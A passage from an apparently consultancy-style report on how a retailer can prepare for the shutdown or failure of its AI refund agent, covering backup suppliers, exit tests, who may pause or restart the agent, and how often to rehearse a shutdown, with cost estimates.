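Customer service would be vulnerable if that happened. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, warns that if an AI service degrades or disappears, customers are unlikely to distinguish between the company serving them and its model provider. The retailer would still owe refunds on the same terms, regardless of what the US government had done to its supplier.

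More imposed shutdowns are possible. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced several bills between July and September, including an AI Kill Switch Act that would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when it would be justified. A retailer cannot resolve these questions, but it can find out what it would do the morning after a shutdown.

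### Substitute suppliers and exit tests

Forrester calls buying from a supplier in another country an understandable but wrong response to the June order, because a European or Chinese model is subject to its own government and export rules. It recommends being able to move work between suppliers, testing replacements before they are needed and listing every process that depends on one named model. The list should include software from other vendors, since the retailer's complaint-sorting tool may depend on the same model as its refund agent.

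A replacement can be an older model from the same supplier, a model from a different supplier, a set of fixed rules or a group of clerks. The older model is easiest to install, and it was enough for many Copilot users in June because the order covered only two models. An older model would be useless if the supplier's whole service failed. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advises companies to choose replacements according to the risk of the work rather than accept whatever the supplier switches them to. Work should pause if the company cannot tolerate a change in quality or safety behaviour, and some work may have to "fail back" to people.

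An exit test shows whether the replacement would work. The retailer could run past refund cases through the second model, as it would after an update, and then let that model handle 1% of live cases for a week. It should also time the switch and check that the second model can reach the order system, stays within the same payment limits and produces usable logs. After a real switch, the retailer should review more cases for a few weeks, as after any model change, and lower the payment limit. It should test again before switching back, because the original model may have changed. When Fable 5 returned, for example, Anthropic had added new safeguards to it.

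Backup options aren't always necessary, although Gartner's *First Takes* tells boards to fund minimum ones and describes this as expensive but necessary. Suppose a tested second supplier costs the retailer $50,000 a year, and there is a 10% chance each year of a 19-day outage. If clerks can take over completely, the second supplier saves an average of about $16,000 a year and isn't worth buying for this purpose. If nobody can take over, it saves about $260,000. A company that has already paid to keep its staff in practice may therefore not need a second supplier, unless outages are frequent or people can't do the work.

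### Who may stop the agent?

Regulators have begun to ask whether companies make shutdown decisions in advance. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports on roundtables that Australia's two main financial regulators held with more than 380 organisations in June and July. Participants suggested that boards ask whether the firm has made its key shutdown and escalation decisions before an incident and tested them under pressure. The firm should treat it as a priority gap if people would be debating such a decision for the first time during an incident. Much of the discussion concerned cyberattacks, but these questions apply equally to a failing agent.

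The head of customer service, as system owner, needs the power to pause the agent. The supervisor on duty and the engineer on call need it too, because she won't always be available. So does the risk function, in case she hesitates because a pause would reduce her reported savings. Sharing the power widely is safe when clerks can take over, because a mistaken or even malicious pause costs only $8,220 a day. If a pause would cost $137,000 a day, the retailer might let the supervisor stop the agent for an hour and require approval from the owner or the chief operating officer for anything longer.

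Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. The owner and the risk function should both have to approve the restart, after someone has found the cause of the problem and tested the repaired agent on past cases. Otherwise a manager under pressure to clear the queue may turn a faulty agent back on. The decision to decommission can wait for senior managers, since a paused agent does little further harm.

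People will use this authority only if it does not damage their careers. At a threshold of 2%, as many as 49 in 50 pauses may turn out to have been unnecessary, so if a company demands an apology for each false alarm, its staff will soon wait for certainty before pausing the system. Nine unnecessary one-day pauses cost about $74,000 in total, less than a fifth of the cost of one day of a systemic fault.

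The retailer can put in writing that it won't discipline anyone for pausing the system in good faith. It can also charge the cost of a pause to a central budget and leave it out of the department's savings target. A short review should follow each pause, mainly to improve the alarm. Managers should look just as closely at alarms that staff ignored, because otherwise only the people who pause the system will have to explain themselves.

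### How often to rehearse

A rehearsal should begin with an alarm and end with the agent working normally again. The person on duty has to find the instructions, stop the agent and its copies, deal with queued payments, tell customers what is happening and hand the cases to clerks. The restart needs practice too, because the agent might then pay refunds that clerks have already paid. RTS 6 requires firms to run stress tests without affecting live trading, which is sensible when an error could disturb a market. The retailer can instead rehearse on the live agent, which also tests whether the real switches work.

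A two-hour rehearsal affects about 230 cases and costs the retailer about $700 in lost savings. It also takes time to prepare. A full day costs $8,220 but shows whether clerks can keep up once the novelty has worn off. If rehearsals shorten a systemic fault by one day, they save an average of about $20,500 a year. Four full-day rehearsals would cost more than that, but three short ones and one full day would cost about $10,000.

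The retailer should therefore rehearse every quarter, with one full-day test a year, ideally shortly before Christmas. It should also hold a short rehearsal after any major change to the agent, the payment system or the on-call staff. At least one rehearsal a year should be unannounced and on a weekend, because a fault that begins on a Friday evening could otherwise cost over $800,000 before anyone senior returns to work.
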